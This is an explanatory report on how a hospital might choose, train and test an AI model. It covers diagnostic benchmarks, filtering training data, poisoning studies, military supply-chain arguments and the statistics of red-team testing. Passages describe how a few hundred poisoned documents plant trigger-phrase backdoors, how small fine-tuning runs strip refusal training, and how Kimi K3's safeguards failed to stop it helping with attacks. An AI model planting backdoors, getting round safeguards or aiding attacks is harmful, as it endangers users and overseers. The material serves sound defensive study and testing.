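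The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulations. Each began with two or three sentences about the patient. A second language model held the full case file and released a finding only when the system asked for it. If the file had no result for a test, this model generated a plausible one, so that a missing result wouldn't reveal that the test would not lead to the diagnosis. A third model compared the final diagnosis with the published one.

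A later version of the study appeared in Science in October 2026, when Microsoft AI announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to IT之家's Chinese news report *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the journal cases correctly, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult reference works. On more common emergency cases, it was right 1.7 times as often as physicians. The report also notes that the study didn't include specialists, who usually handle cases as hard as the journal's.

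The structure can help with diagnosis, as in a case described in 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026). The patient had suffered months of falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own pursued nerve disorders and ended with a vague explanation that combined several causes. MAI-DxO connected the gum and tooth problems with the patient's earlier stomach surgery and lack of fruit in their diet, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

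Across all the cases, though, the choice of model mattered more than the five roles did. The 2025 preprint gives enough detail to separate the two effects.

| System | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, short prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, economical setting | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

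Replacing GPT-4o with o3 added 29 points under the same short prompt. Adding the five roles to o3 added at most another 7 points, although the average gain across models from several providers was 11. The five-role structure had a greater effect on cost: its economical setting matched o3's accuracy with about 70% less spending on tests and visits. IT之家 likewise attributes much of the later system's accuracy to stronger base models and reports that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best.

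MAI-DxO is strong evidence that a hospital can get expert-level diagnostic reasoning from a general model, at least in simulation. It is weaker evidence against specialised models, because none of the 15 models in the preprint was tuned for medicine. Microsoft is pursuing both approaches. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* mentions a healthcare model the company is creating with the Mayo Clinic, and 字母榜 reports that Microsoft plans to let real patients use MAI-DxO at an American medical centre.

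The hospital could apply the idea by having its model reread each draft as a sceptical pharmacist. But the same model would write and review the draft and might make the same mistake twice, so this couldn't replace a check outside the model.

### Law and mental health

The best-known comparison in law tests the effect of access to legal documents more than the effect of specialised weights. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) examined research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve material from legal databases before answering. The products gave false answers, or cited sources that didn't support them, between 17% and 33% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without the databases. A lawyer would still have to catch the products' errors. The study tested 2024 versions built on models that are now out of date, so the ranking may be more reliable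 today than the exact error rates.

In mental health, there is a randomised trial with patients, a rarer kind of evidence. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot fine-tuned on therapy conversations written by experts. Of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, about half were assigned to use Therabot for four weeks and the rest to a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51% among the users and those of anxiety by 31%, both significantly more than on the waiting list.

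The Therabot trial is much more relevant to a hospital than an exam score because it measured whether patients improved. But the comparison group, people on a waiting list, had no chatbot, so the trial can't show whether Therabot's special training helped or whether a general model with a careful system prompt would have done as well. Staff also monitored the conversations and corrected unsuitable replies, such as medical advice, so a clinic that used the chatbot without supervision couldn't count on the same results.

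### What these tests reveal about following rules

Nearly all of these studies measured knowledge or skill. The licensing questions, the French exam, the meta-analyses, the jargon tests and MAI-DxO's cases all score models on correct answers, and none includes a question the model must decline. The Therabot trial measured symptoms. Its staff noted inappropriate replies, but the trial had no general chatbot for comparison.

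Two of the studies incidentally recorded whether models followed a simple rule. Buskila's prompt required every answer to be in a fixed format that software could read. Without retrieval, MedGemma failed to use the format in 0.47% of its answers (about 18 of 3,819), even after two more attempts at each, while Gemma never failed. MedGemma was therefore slightly worse at following this instruction, although it was better at medicine. Its medical training may not be the cause, because Buskila used a compressed copy of MedGemma made by a member of the public.

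Warner and colleagues noticed the same tendency in early tests. Small models and medical models were more likely than others to ignore formatting instructions, although even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when told to be brief. The researchers therefore wrote a more forgiving grading program, which accepts a correct answer in several forms. That is sensible for measuring medical knowledge, but the scores then leave out the failures that a deployer with a strict rule would most want to see.

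Ignoring a format is far less serious than stating a child's dose, and one failing may not predict the other. Medical training could still work against the hospital's rule, because medical questions and answers mostly teach a model to give the answer, so it might state a child's dose when asked for one. No study here tested this, but the hospital could easily do so by giving MedGemma and Gemma the same system prompt and the same questions about children, then counting the doses each one states.

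## What control over training data and weights allows

A hospital may want its own model, even if a rented one has more medical knowledge, so that it can find out what data the model was trained on, remove a subject from that data, examine the model's internals after a failure, or run it on a network with no internet connection. Which of these it can do depends on how it gets the model.

| Position | Inspect the data | Remove material | Examine internals | Keep the model unchanged | Run it offline |
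|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use through an interface | No | No | No | Only until the provider retires the version | No |
| Fine-tuning through a provider | Only its own examples | Only from its own examples | No | Only until the provider retires the base model | No |
| Holding an open-weight model | Its own examples, and the rest if the developer published it | From its own examples; it can only suppress the rest | Yes | Yes | Yes, with enough hardware |
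| Training from scratch | Yes | Yes, before training | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Engineers at a hospital that has a model's weights can study and alter its internal activity, which is how researchers raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with its system prompt. But they can't tell from the weights what the model was trained on. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) write that developers of open-weight models don't release their training data and often disclose little beyond the number of tokens. They released their own model, the Swiss Apertus, with its data-preparation scripts and training code. A hospital that downloads it can find out what data it was trained on, but would have to retrain the model to remove any of that data.

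The hardware needed to run a model offline grows with the model's size. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion weights, which fill about 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights and would need 2,800 gigabytes even at one byte each. A model's licence can also restrict how it is used. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's licence allows modification and exempts internal use from its extra conditions, but use no longer counts as internal when third parties receive the model's output. An assistant for ward staff would probably qualify for the exemption, while one for patients might not.

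A model that never changes also keeps its faults. Baptista (2026) notes in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* that a developer is less able to update safeguards once copies of the weights have spread. The hospital would have to find and install any improvements itself.

### Filtering a subject out of the training data

Filtering removes documents before the model trains on them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered out biology that might help someone make a weapon. A language model drew up a list of key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on the subject. Software then searched every training document for these terms and kept those with fewer than two, which were about 92% of the total. This search took little computation. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, then estimated how likely each remaining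 document was to contain the unwanted material, and those above a set threshold were discarded. The classifier needed only 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

The keyword search alone discards many harmless documents. In the last phase of training, which used more specialised text, it would have removed 9.36% of documents, and adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%. In the main phase, the researchers used the keyword search alone for all their filtered models, which removed 8.42% of documents. They preferred to lose some harmless documents rather than miss harmful ones.

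They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. They measured dangerous knowledge with a public multiple-choice test, but always picking the longest answer scored 46% on it. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model scored each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version and showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

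O'Brien and colleagues also tried to replace dangerous facts with false ones by mixing deliberately incorrect biology documents into the last phase of training. This gave no clear protection beyond filtering, and fine-tuning on such documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Why lost knowledge is harder to restore than a refused answer

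The chance that a user gets a correct answer to a dangerous question is the chance that the model attempts an answer multiplied by the chance that an attempted answer is correct. Training the model to refuse makes an attempt less likely, while filtering its training data makes an attempted answer less likely to be correct.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 90% of the questions it was trained to refuse but attempts only 1% of them. The user gets a correct answer 0.9% of the time. If an attacker fine-tunes the model until it always attempts an answer, that rises to 90%. Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples to undo much of a model's refusal training, because the examples didn't have to teach the model any facts. If a model instead had the subject filtered out of its training data and answers every four-option question by guessing, it is right 25% of the time, and making it more willing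 to answer doesn't improve that. The attacker has to train it on text that contains the facts.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models on the kind of material they had filtered out. Safeguards added after pretraining typically fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models resisted it throughout tests of up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't give them the missing knowledge either. The same Wikipedia training quickly defeated circuit-breaking, a method that scrambles the internal activity that dangerous text produces. Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals.

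Ten thousand steps is not much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone able to run it could run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think the harder part would be obtaining good data, since the test and documents they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make. Their models were small and weak by current standards, so the experiment doesn't show how well a flagship model trained on filtered data would resist the same attack.

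A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. When the researchers added a passage containing the answer to each question, the filtered models did well. Circuit-breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages.

The hospital could in theory filter children's doses out of a model's training data, but the assistant would still find them in the copy of the formulary it searches. Removing them from that copy would work better and requires no training. Filtering also lowers the wrong quantity. The hospital needs a low a, which means a model that declines and refers the nurse to the pharmacist. A model that had never seen a child's dose might still invent one. While a wrong answer about a weapon is harmless, a wrong dose is more dangerous than a right one.

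The research supports this distinction between what a model knows and how it behaves. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke than models trained with it. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply, which a model can show without special knowledge.

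### Moonshot's cut to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried a later and narrower kind of removal on a much larger model. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with extensive further training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during this training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both, kept the ordinary programming tasks, and released the weights in early November 2026.

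To measure the effect of cutting Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Each model received a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had three attempts to exploit the flaw and run code of its choice. The uncut version succeeded on 90.5% of tasks and the released one on 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports success rates of 33.3% for Kimi K3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model.

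The cut doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it reversed only about a sixth of the 57-point gain over Kimi K3 from the new training, and the released model is still good at hacking. This is probably because Moonshot started from a model that had already finished pretraining, so anything Kimi K3 had learned about hacking was still in the weights, and because finding flaws draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Practice at reading code is spread throughout the training data, unlike a fact about a particular virus, which may appear in only a few thousand documents.

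Moonshot aimed only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as Baptista quotes the company, and it said closed models were still ahead. The test also doesn't show how quickly someone could restore the missing skill by fine-tuning the public weights.

A deployer also could not assume that a model of this family would refuse to help with attacks. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, and The Decoder reports that its safeguards did not stop it from helping. This gives a hospital another reason to restrict its agent's tools, because a hijacked agent could use the model's skills against the hospital's network.

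### A few hundred poisoned documents

Control over training data also matters because an attacker may try to poison it by planting documents that teach the model a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger phrase, such as the three secret words Qi and colleagues used. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

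Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. Larger models were trained on more text, about 20 tokens per weight in the standard runs. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each contained some ordinary writing, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

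The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, the exponential of the average penalty per token. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. They counted a rise of 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, so for the largest model they made up

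420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

of the training text. The largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and it didn't protect them.

Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they ended with a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. The attack also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The models behaved normally when the trigger was absent or replaced with a similar phrase.

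These backdoors were simple, and a more complicated one might need more documents. Earlier studies disagree about whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, and Souly and colleagues didn't test this. In one of their experiments, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

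A hospital that trains on its own data can't dilute bad examples by adding good ones, so it should limit how many examples any one person can contribute. With only 2,000 conversations, it can also have someone read them all. A developer training a model from scratch has more control over the data than anyone else, but has far too much of it to read in full. If a collection of a billion documents contained 250 poisoned ones, reviewers who read 100,000 at random would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing even one.

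A hospital that downloads weights usually can't check the training data, and its tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. If the data were published, an engineer who noticed strange behaviour could search it for the trigger phrase. The Apertus team published the artificial documents it had added to its training data for research on poisoning. Without published data, the hospital has to rely on limits outside the model, such as its code check for children's doses. Controlling which outside documents the assistant reads also gives an attacker fewer ways to deliver the trigger.

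Renting a model doesn't remove this risk. The provider may screen its data more carefully than a hospital could, but the hospital has to take that on trust.

### The case for separate military models

These weaknesses may justify armed forces avoiding commercial models altogether. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that military AI may need to be separated from commercial foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies sell to everyone. They focus mainly on intelligence, surveillance and target selection.

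Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that restricting the sale of personal data will achieve little if models trained on it remain available. Companies train foundation models on information about civilians, taken from the web or bought from data brokers, and the same information can help an army identify and track people. Because the models are sold publicly, an enemy can use them too, and attackers can extract some training data just by studying a model's outputs.

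Military engineers normally have to trace every part of a system's supply chain to show that nobody has tampered with it. They can't do this for a commercial model built from web pages of unknown origin and ratings by unidentified workers, any of whom could plant a backdoor. Attacks developed on one model often work on others, so an enemy could practise on a public model and then attack a military version of it. Khlaaf and colleagues expect such attacks to get past any guardrails or fine-tuning the military adds.

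The poisoning experiments, published a year later, strengthen the supply-chain argument because they suggest that an attacker needs to add only a few hundred documents to the training data. Building a separate military model doesn't solve the personal-data problem, because an army's enemies can still buy the commercial model, which contains the same civilians' data. Only removing that data from commercial models would prevent this, and Khlaaf and colleagues ask policymakers to consider doing so.

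Khlaaf and colleagues concede that a military-only model would still make mistakes and could leak its training data through its outputs. It would also need trillions of tokens of text, which few armed forces could supply from their own archives. Training it on the open web would bring back the untraceable sources that separation was meant to avoid.

The loss in capability depends on how far the separation goes. An army that runs a downloaded open-weight model on a closed network gives up relatively little, since Mozilla puts open models only about four months behind closed ones in general. The gap can be wider in particular fields. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that beat the open-weight GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but, as The Decoder reports, trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Running a downloaded model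 on a closed network protects the army's secrets and keeps the model available, but it does not make the training data traceable, because the model is still a commercial foundation model with a hidden training set.

A traceable model built from scratch would probably give up much more capability. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many weights as the larger Apertus model. Khlaaf and colleagues argue, however, that models built for one military purpose do better at their task than general ones. That is plausible for a narrow job such as recognising vehicles in aerial photographs, but less convincing for reading reports and answering open-ended questions, since large general models have repeatedly overtaken specialised ones in medicine and finance.

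The case for separation is therefore strongest for choosing targets, where a hidden fault could kill people and a narrow model may be good enough. It is much weaker for drafting and translation, where people can check the output before anyone acts on it.

### What it takes to build a model

Apertus shows what a public institution needs to train a large model from scratch. The project produced two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. Its report lists 102 people: 17 in the core team, 70 other contributors, 12 advisers and 3 leaders. They came from ten institutions, including two federal universities, the national supercomputing centre and a law firm. Many presumably worked on it part-time, but few hospitals could assemble even the core team.

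Training used up to 4,096 graphics processors at once, on a public supercomputer. The report's main figures allow a rough estimate of the price. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so the larger model needed about

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

If each processor performed 300 trillion operations a second, that would take about 5.8 million processor-hours, or roughly two months with all 4,096 running. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the final run would cost nearly $12 million. This estimate leaves out salaries, earlier experiments, failed runs and the smaller model.

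The same method gives an estimate of about $42,000 to train one of the models in *Deep Ignorance*. A hospital could afford that, but O'Brien and colleagues weren't trying to build models that could compete even with others of the same size.

Much of the work on Apertus went into the kind of control over data that Khlaaf and colleagues want. The team excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, and applied opt-outs from January 2025 to pages collected earlier. It also filtered out personal information and toxic text. To prevent memorisation, it used the Goldfish objective, which leaves some tokens out of the training loss so that the model never learns a complete passage word for word. This worked even for text repeated 128 times in training. It makes documents harder to extract from the model, although a model can still reveal a fact about someone without repeating the original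 sentence.

Apertus rivalled some open-weight models of similar size in 2025, especially in languages other than English. A hospital can now download it without paying for its development, and gets nearly everything in the last row of the table except the choice of training data. The hospital would still have to make the assistant follow its rule about children's doses. Hernández-Cano and colleagues warn that Apertus can invent facts and behave unsafely, and advise against deploying it without extensive further training and testing for the particular use.

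## How to test whether a guardrail is reliable enough

Before testing whether its assistant is reliable enough, the hospital has to decide how many failures it would accept. Suppose staff ask 1,000 questions about children a year, and the hospital would tolerate one forbidden dose in ten years. The assistant may then fail on at most 1 in 10,000 of those questions. Busier services need lower failure rates. A national assistant that fails in 0.1% of its 10,000 daily conversations fails ten times a day.

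### What a clean test proves

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 trials without a failure. Kaur also calculates how often an assistant with a given failure rate would complete a test without failing.

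| True failure rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 5,000 trials | 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 60.7% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 questions. An assistant that fails ten times as often as the hospital allows would still have about a one in eight chance of completing a test of that size without a single failure.

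Small tests are still useful for detecting common failures. If a guardrailed model answers 520 test questions without a failure, the odds that its failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14, but the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by a factor of only 1.3.

If a failure turns up, the test has to be longer. Keeping the bound at 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,400 trials with one failure and about 63,000 with two. The hospital should set the number of trials and the number of failures allowed before it starts, because a tester who can keep adding trials until the result looks good will pass too many bad assistants. If the hospital rewrites the prompt after seeing a failure, it has a new assistant and must start again with new questions.

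A code check behind the assistant reduces the testing needed by less than one might hope. Suppose the assistant and the check each pass 15,000 tests, which puts each failure rate below about 1 in 5,000. If their failures were independent, the combined rate would be below about 1 in 25 million, but the failures may coincide. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a bound that doesn't assume independence. When both layers must fail before harm occurs, the bound is 3 divided by the total number of tests passed, here 30,000, or 1 in 10,000.

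### When trials are not independent

Testers often build a large test by rewording a small number of questions, and an assistant that fails on one version is more likely to fail on the others. A standard correction divides the number of trials by the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of versions of each question, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With 25 versions and a correlation of 0.1, D is 3.4. The hospital's 30,000 trials would then provide about as much information as 8,800 independent ones, and the bound would rise to roughly 1 in 2,900. Kaur considers this correction a rough guide and recommends using a statistical model of the groups to calculate the final figure.

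Repeating one wording can't replace testing new questions. At a temperature of zero, 25 runs should give the same reply 25 times, so they count as one trial. At higher temperatures, repeats show how often that wording fails, which a single run can't show. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) sampled the same safety prompts many times and found that models with similar scores on a few samples could have very different failure rates. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), the estimated failure rate was near zero after a few samples and stabilized only after a moderate number.

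Results also need a clear unit. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a harmful response. It didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't work out the rate per response, which is the rate users experience. The unit also matters if the hospital asks ten questions in one conversation. A dose stated in one answer makes a dose in later answers more likely, so the whole conversation counts as one trial.

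Most of the risk may come from a few unusual wordings. Suppose one wording in 1,000 makes the assistant state a dose half the time, and the rest never do. The average failure rate is then 0.05%, but a test of 300 wordings has a 74% chance of not including any of the bad ones.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate the risk from untested wordings. For each test query, they estimated the probability p that a reply would show the unwanted behaviour, either from the model's token probabilities or by sampling many replies. The highest p rose in a regular way with the number of queries, and −ln of that p shrank by about the same proportion with each tenfold increase.

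Suppose the worst of 100 wordings has a p of 0.1% and the worst of 1,000 has a p of 1%. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in wordings, the forecast is 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 and 13% for the worst of 100,000. The real method fits a line to the ten highest values, not just two points. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts are too imprecise to prove that an assistant meets a limit, but a hospital can use them as a warning that failures will appear at scale even if its test found none.

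### Average and consistent performance

Two assistants with the same 97% average accuracy can fail in different ways. One might have a 3% chance of failing each time it answers any question, while the other always fails on the same 3% of questions. If a tester asks each question four times, the first assistant gets all four answers right on 0.97⁴, or about 89%, of the questions, and the second on 97%. The second is easier to repair, because the tester can find the questions it fails and look for what they have in common.

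*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency directly, using 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right on every repeat of every variant in a family. One weaker model could solve nearly every family within four tries but solved only 18.6% of them consistently.

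The researchers started from prompts that at least one of five models had failed, so models would do better on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and the hospital's assistant only reads text. A tester could still use the method by asking for the same child's dose with an age, a weight, a school year or a date of birth, and passing the assistant on that set of questions only if every reply to every version follows the rule.

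### Testers who adapt

A fixed set of questions lets the hospital compare one version of its assistant with the next, but it reveals only the failures its writers thought to test for. It also becomes less useful once someone has tuned the prompt or the training data to pass it. An adaptive tester uses each reply to choose the next question, as a determined user would.

Even a user who learns nothing from the replies can succeed through persistence. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is

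1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The true figure could be lower for someone who keeps repeating a wording that never works, and higher for someone who learns from each refusal. Paid attackers in the IH-Challenge experiment also broke some rules by persisting.

Kaur points out that an adaptive campaign of 100 questions counts as one trial, because each question depends on the replies before it. One unsuccessful campaign can still be strong evidence that an assistant is reliable. Suppose a team of testers can break an unreliable assistant 90% of the time and a reliable one 10% of the time. The team is then nine times as likely to fail to break the assistant if it is reliable (90% against 10%). A fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that the failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. If the team could break reliable assistants 85% of the time, an unsuccessful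 campaign would be only 1.5 times as likely with a reliable assistant (15% against 10%) and would be very weak evidence.

The hospital therefore needs to know how good its testers are. It could give them several copies of the assistant, including one with the dosing rule removed and one with a known gap, without telling them which is which. If they can't break the weakened copies, their failure to break the real one is weak evidence that it is reliable.

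### Over-refusal, setting and language

To catch over-refusal, the hospital needs a second set of questions about adults and a limit on how many of those questions the assistant may refuse. It should report the refusal rate separately from the rate of stated doses, because a combined score like OffTopicEval's can hide a bad result on either one.

The test for over-refusal can be much smaller, since the hospital can tolerate a higher rate. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing programs that control simulated robots, gives the number of trials needed to show with 90% confidence that a failure rate is at most 5%. The test needs 45 trials if there are no failures, 77 if there is one and 105 if there are two.

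A provider's filters can cause additional refusals. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's safeguards routed queries on some topics to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), these safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes by harmless requests. The hospital should test the whole system as staff will use it, with retrieval, filters and the code check on, and record which part caused each refusal.

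The test questions also have to resemble the ones staff ask. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found the prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the messages. Such sets may still represent deliberate attacks well, but passing them, however many times, doesn't put a limit on the failure rate for ordinary questions. The hospital's pharmacists probably have records of questions from the wards, which would be a better source once someone has removed the patients' details.

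Each language needs enough trials of its own. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists apply the rule of three to subgroups such as age and sex. If 2,700 of the hospital's 3,000 clean trials are in English and 300 are in Polish, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.11% for English and 1% for Polish.

### The errors of the grader

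A pharmacist spending 30 seconds on each reply would need 250 hours to read 30,000 of them, so most testers use code or a judge model, though both can miss violations. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical studies, advises them to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before drawing conclusions from a study that found none.

If the hospital's judge catches 80% of violations, the chance of recording a failure in a trial falls from p to 0.8p, so the hospital needs 29,956/0.8, or about 37,400, clean trials. False alarms are a smaller problem. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of good replies, someone has to read about 300 of every 30,000.

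There is also a formula for correcting a judge's errors, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend. If f is the share of replies the judge flags, s the share of violations it catches and a the share of good replies it wrongly flags, the violation rate is

v = (f − a)/(s − a)

The testers estimate s and a from a sample of replies that people have also graded. In one of the paper's examples, about 200 human-graded replies gave a 95% interval less than ten points wide. That might be precise enough for over-refusal, but it is far too wide for rare violations. With s at 80%, a at 1% and f at 1.01%, the formula gives a violation rate of 0.013%. If a were 0.9%, the rate would be 0.14%, eleven times as high. For forbidden doses, people should read every flagged reply instead of relying on the correction.

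A judge's error rates also depend on whose replies it is grading. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) scored judges by adding the share of right answers they accepted to the share of wrong answers they rejected, then subtracting 1. A judge that guesses scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 when grading answers from Qwen 2.5 but 0.09 when grading answers from Gemma 3. Using one set of error rates for both models could make the better model look worse. If the hospital compares a prompted assistant with a fine-tuned one, it should check the judge on replies from each.

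Judge models have particular trouble when system and user instructions conflict, as they can under the hospital's rule. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) had 16 judges compare pairs of replies to prompts in which these instructions often conflicted. It scored the judges by rank correlation, which is 1 for the correct order, 0 for guessing and −1 for the reverse order. Fourteen scored below zero, and the best scored 0.21. In one case, the system prompt required three bullet points and the user asked for five, and the judges preferred the reply with five. A judge that made the same error would mark the hospital's assistant down for withholding a dose that a nurse had requested.

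The judges did better when they had a checklist of requirements to verify one by one. With a checklist, the best judge, Gemini-3-Pro, reached a correlation of 0.61 across the whole benchmark, compared with 0.76 for people. But all the general models were still worse at spotting broken requirements than at confirming kept ones. Newer judges may be better. The hospital can test its judge by planting replies that state a child's dose in different ways and counting how many the judge catches. The hospital should ask the judge a narrow question, such as whether the reply states a dose for someone who is or may be under 18, and never which of two replies is better. Wen and colleagues didn't examine differences between languages, so the planted replies should cover every language in use.

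### A test plan

The same plan works for a prompted, a fine-tuned and a purpose-built assistant, because every step looks only at what the assistant does.

1. Define a violation, and settle doubtful cases in advance, such as a 17-year-old patient or a reply that quotes a child's dose while declining to recommend it.
2. Set separate limits, for example 1 in 10,000 for stated doses, 1% for refusals that don't mention the pharmacist and 5% for adult questions turned away.
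3. Record the exact prompt, model version or weights, settings, retrieved documents and filters.
4. Collect questions from the wards in every language, group the variants, and keep the test questions away from whoever writes the prompt or the training data.
5. Fix the number of trials and permitted failures, then run each family of questions in fresh conversations, with a separate test of long ones.
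6. Have several teams attack the assistant independently, with weakened copies mixed in.
7. Measure the grader on planted violations, and have people read every reply it flags.
8. Publish the counts and the upper bounds for the assistant alone and for the whole system.

Choosing between two assistants can take more trials than approving one. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 questions per assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting that one fails 0.5% of the time and the other 1%. Putting an upper bound of 1% on a single assistant's failure rate takes 300 questions with no failures.

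Most results apply only to the configuration that produced them.

| Result | New prompt | New weights | New version from the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated doses, over-refusal and adaptive attacks | Lapses | Lapses | Lapses |
| Pharmacology score | Recheck a sample | Lapses | Lapses |
| Refusal of dangerous requests | Recheck a sample | Lapses | Lapses |
| Judge's error rates | Recheck on new replies | Lapses | Lapses |
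| Code check on planted doses | Stands | Stands | Stands |

The last row has a catch, since a new model may word doses in ways that nobody planted.

A newer version of a model can be better in one respect and worse in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in long conversations, the model handled requests about biological weapons better than Opus 5 but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. Filters also change, so a hospital's over-refusal rate could shift even if the model's own behaviour did not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that the company adjusted that model's filters so that they wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch.

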